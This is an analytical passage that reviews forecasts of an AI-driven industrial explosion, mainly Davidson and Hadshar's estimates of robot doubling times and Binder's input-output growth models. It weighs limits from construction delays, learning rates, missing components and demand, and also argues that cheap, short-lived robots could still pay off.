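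### Forecasts of rapid growth in robot numbers

Some researchers forecast physical growth so fast that it seems to contradict these estimates. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research group Forethought, describe what could happen once AI can do most mental work. AI would first direct human workers, and robots would later take over the physical work, including making more robots. They estimate that with today's physical technology, the number of robots might double in about a year at first, though an appendix gives "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

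They expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing workers closer to the level of the best would double output, running companies better would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. Multiplying these factors probably overstates the gain, since well-run companies are productive partly because they have productive workers. If the tripling already includes the entire gain from better workers, output would rise sixfold.

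Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. They base this range on Goldman Sachs figures for how fast robots were getting cheaper: 40 percent a year recently, and 15 to 20 percent a year in an earlier forecast. Cost is a rough measure of technology, and price is even rougher. At its recent rate of decline, the cost of making a Unitree humanoid would take nearly eight years to halve, though prices have fallen much faster. The production cost of the company's quadrupeds halved in about three years, which is within the estimated range.

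Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar growth rate in a different way. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In an economy with a single industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be

g = (1 − a − d) / b

where a is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and services, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the value of equipment and buildings needed to produce one dollar of output a year. If a is 0.5, d is 0.05 and b is 0.6, the economy grows at a rate of 0.75 a year and doubles in about 11 months. Workers do not appear in the formula because robots and computers replace them, and their cost becomes part of a, b and d.

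In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together. Binder estimates that the economy would double every 1.2 years if plants ran as they would in a national emergency, and every nine months if they never stopped. These figures include the costs of robots, computers, harder mining and construction delays, and assume that the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvested half, Binder estimates, it would double every 20 months.

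Today's economy would take longer to get going, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, would take four to five years to double the first time and a little over two years the second. The model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year, which is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's more ambitious estimates. But in the model, a planner with perfect foresight directs all the investment, so real investors would probably be slower.

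### Construction time and learning

Binder's main growth estimate assumes that machines take an average of one month to become productive and buildings take six months. Part 1 cites the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory as the current best. Those are probably working days, since the factory took eight months to produce its first trial cars. Most factories take one to two years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a simple model of why such delays matter. If existing equipment could make k times its own value in new equipment each year, and new equipment takes τ years to start work, the growth rate g satisfies

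g = k × e^(−gτ)

| Yearly output per unit of equipment (k) | Doubling time with no delay | With a 6-month delay | With a 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 1.6 | 5 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 3.5 months | 8 months |

Making equipment ten times as productive speeds up growth tenfold if there is no delay, but only 2.7-fold with a two-year delay. Robots that work day and night can shorten construction, but concrete still has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to raise its yield. Annual doubling is plausible with delays of several months, but doubling every few weeks would require factories that nobody knows how to build.

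Learning matters much more to Davidson and Hadshar's forecast than to Binder's, which assumes no new technology. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from experience curves in other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots rises about 4,000-fold in 5.6 years. If the first doubling takes two years and the growth rate doubles after every five, the same increase takes 16 years.

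Since 2010, the price of lithium-ion cells has halved with about every 2.4 doublings of annual demand, so the range of one to five is reasonable for cost. But halving the cost of making a robot does not halve the time needed to build its factory. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a related problem, that factories or machines could hold back growth if they improve more slowly than robots.

### Robots building robots

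Davidson and Hadshar describe many kinds of machines in many factories that can together make everything the factories contain, so no single robot has to copy itself. Such a system has to include mines, power stations, chip plants and gear-grinding machines, as well as final robot assembly.

Binder argues that the system can grow quickly before it is fully automated. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. This assumes that the workers can learn the remaining task, which may be difficult if it is adjusting a gear-grinding machine to within a few micrometres.

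Missing parts are a harder limit than missing workers. A humanoid that needs 20 reducers can't be completed with 19, and extra motors can't replace the missing one. Input-output tables can hide such shortages because they group many products into each industry. In the discussion of Part 1, a reader suggests that advanced computer chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, but adds that the model could miss a shortage within a larger industry. Precision reducers for robots could be another such case.

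Growth also needs someone to pay for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of earlier forecasts, argues that profits would collapse if owners kept building machines faster than people wanted their products. Binder answers that countries and companies would keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals. This is most convincing for governments in an arms race, which can order machines regardless of consumer demand. A remark posted with Forethought's podcast interview of Binder makes the fair criticism that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

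### Why robot numbers can grow faster than parts improve

Binder's forecast, and Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the first doubling, assume today's physical technology, so they require many more motors, gears and batteries but no new designs. A new solid-state battery could take 12 years to reach production while the number of robots with ordinary lithium-ion batteries doubled every year or two.

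Today's parts may be good enough for much industrial work. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Some amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. The industrial arms and manipulators lacked a cheap and capable controller, which AI would supply.

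Robots also don't need perfect parts to be worth buying. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. If its gears wore out after a year and it cost $15,000 to replace them and the motors, the repair would cost about 6 percent of the roughly $260,000 in wages saved that year. Even at a quarter of a person's speed, the robot would be worth buying.

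Very fast growth would also make durability less important. If production doubles every year, a machine's output in its tenth year is tiny compared with what newer machines make by then. Part 3 concludes that it would make economic sense to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If buyers discount future output at that growth rate, a part that lasts three years is worth 88 percent as much as one that lasts ten, compared with only about 35 percent at today's interest rates of around 5 percent. Buyers in such an economy could therefore accept much shorter life tests.

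More robots would in turn speed up component research by building laboratories, test channels and factories. In the high case for the solid-state cell, the factory stage takes 24 months. If robot crews cut that to six months, the total would fall from five years to three and a half. Work far from a charger, where battery energy limits a robot's range, would still not improve until the new cells were available.
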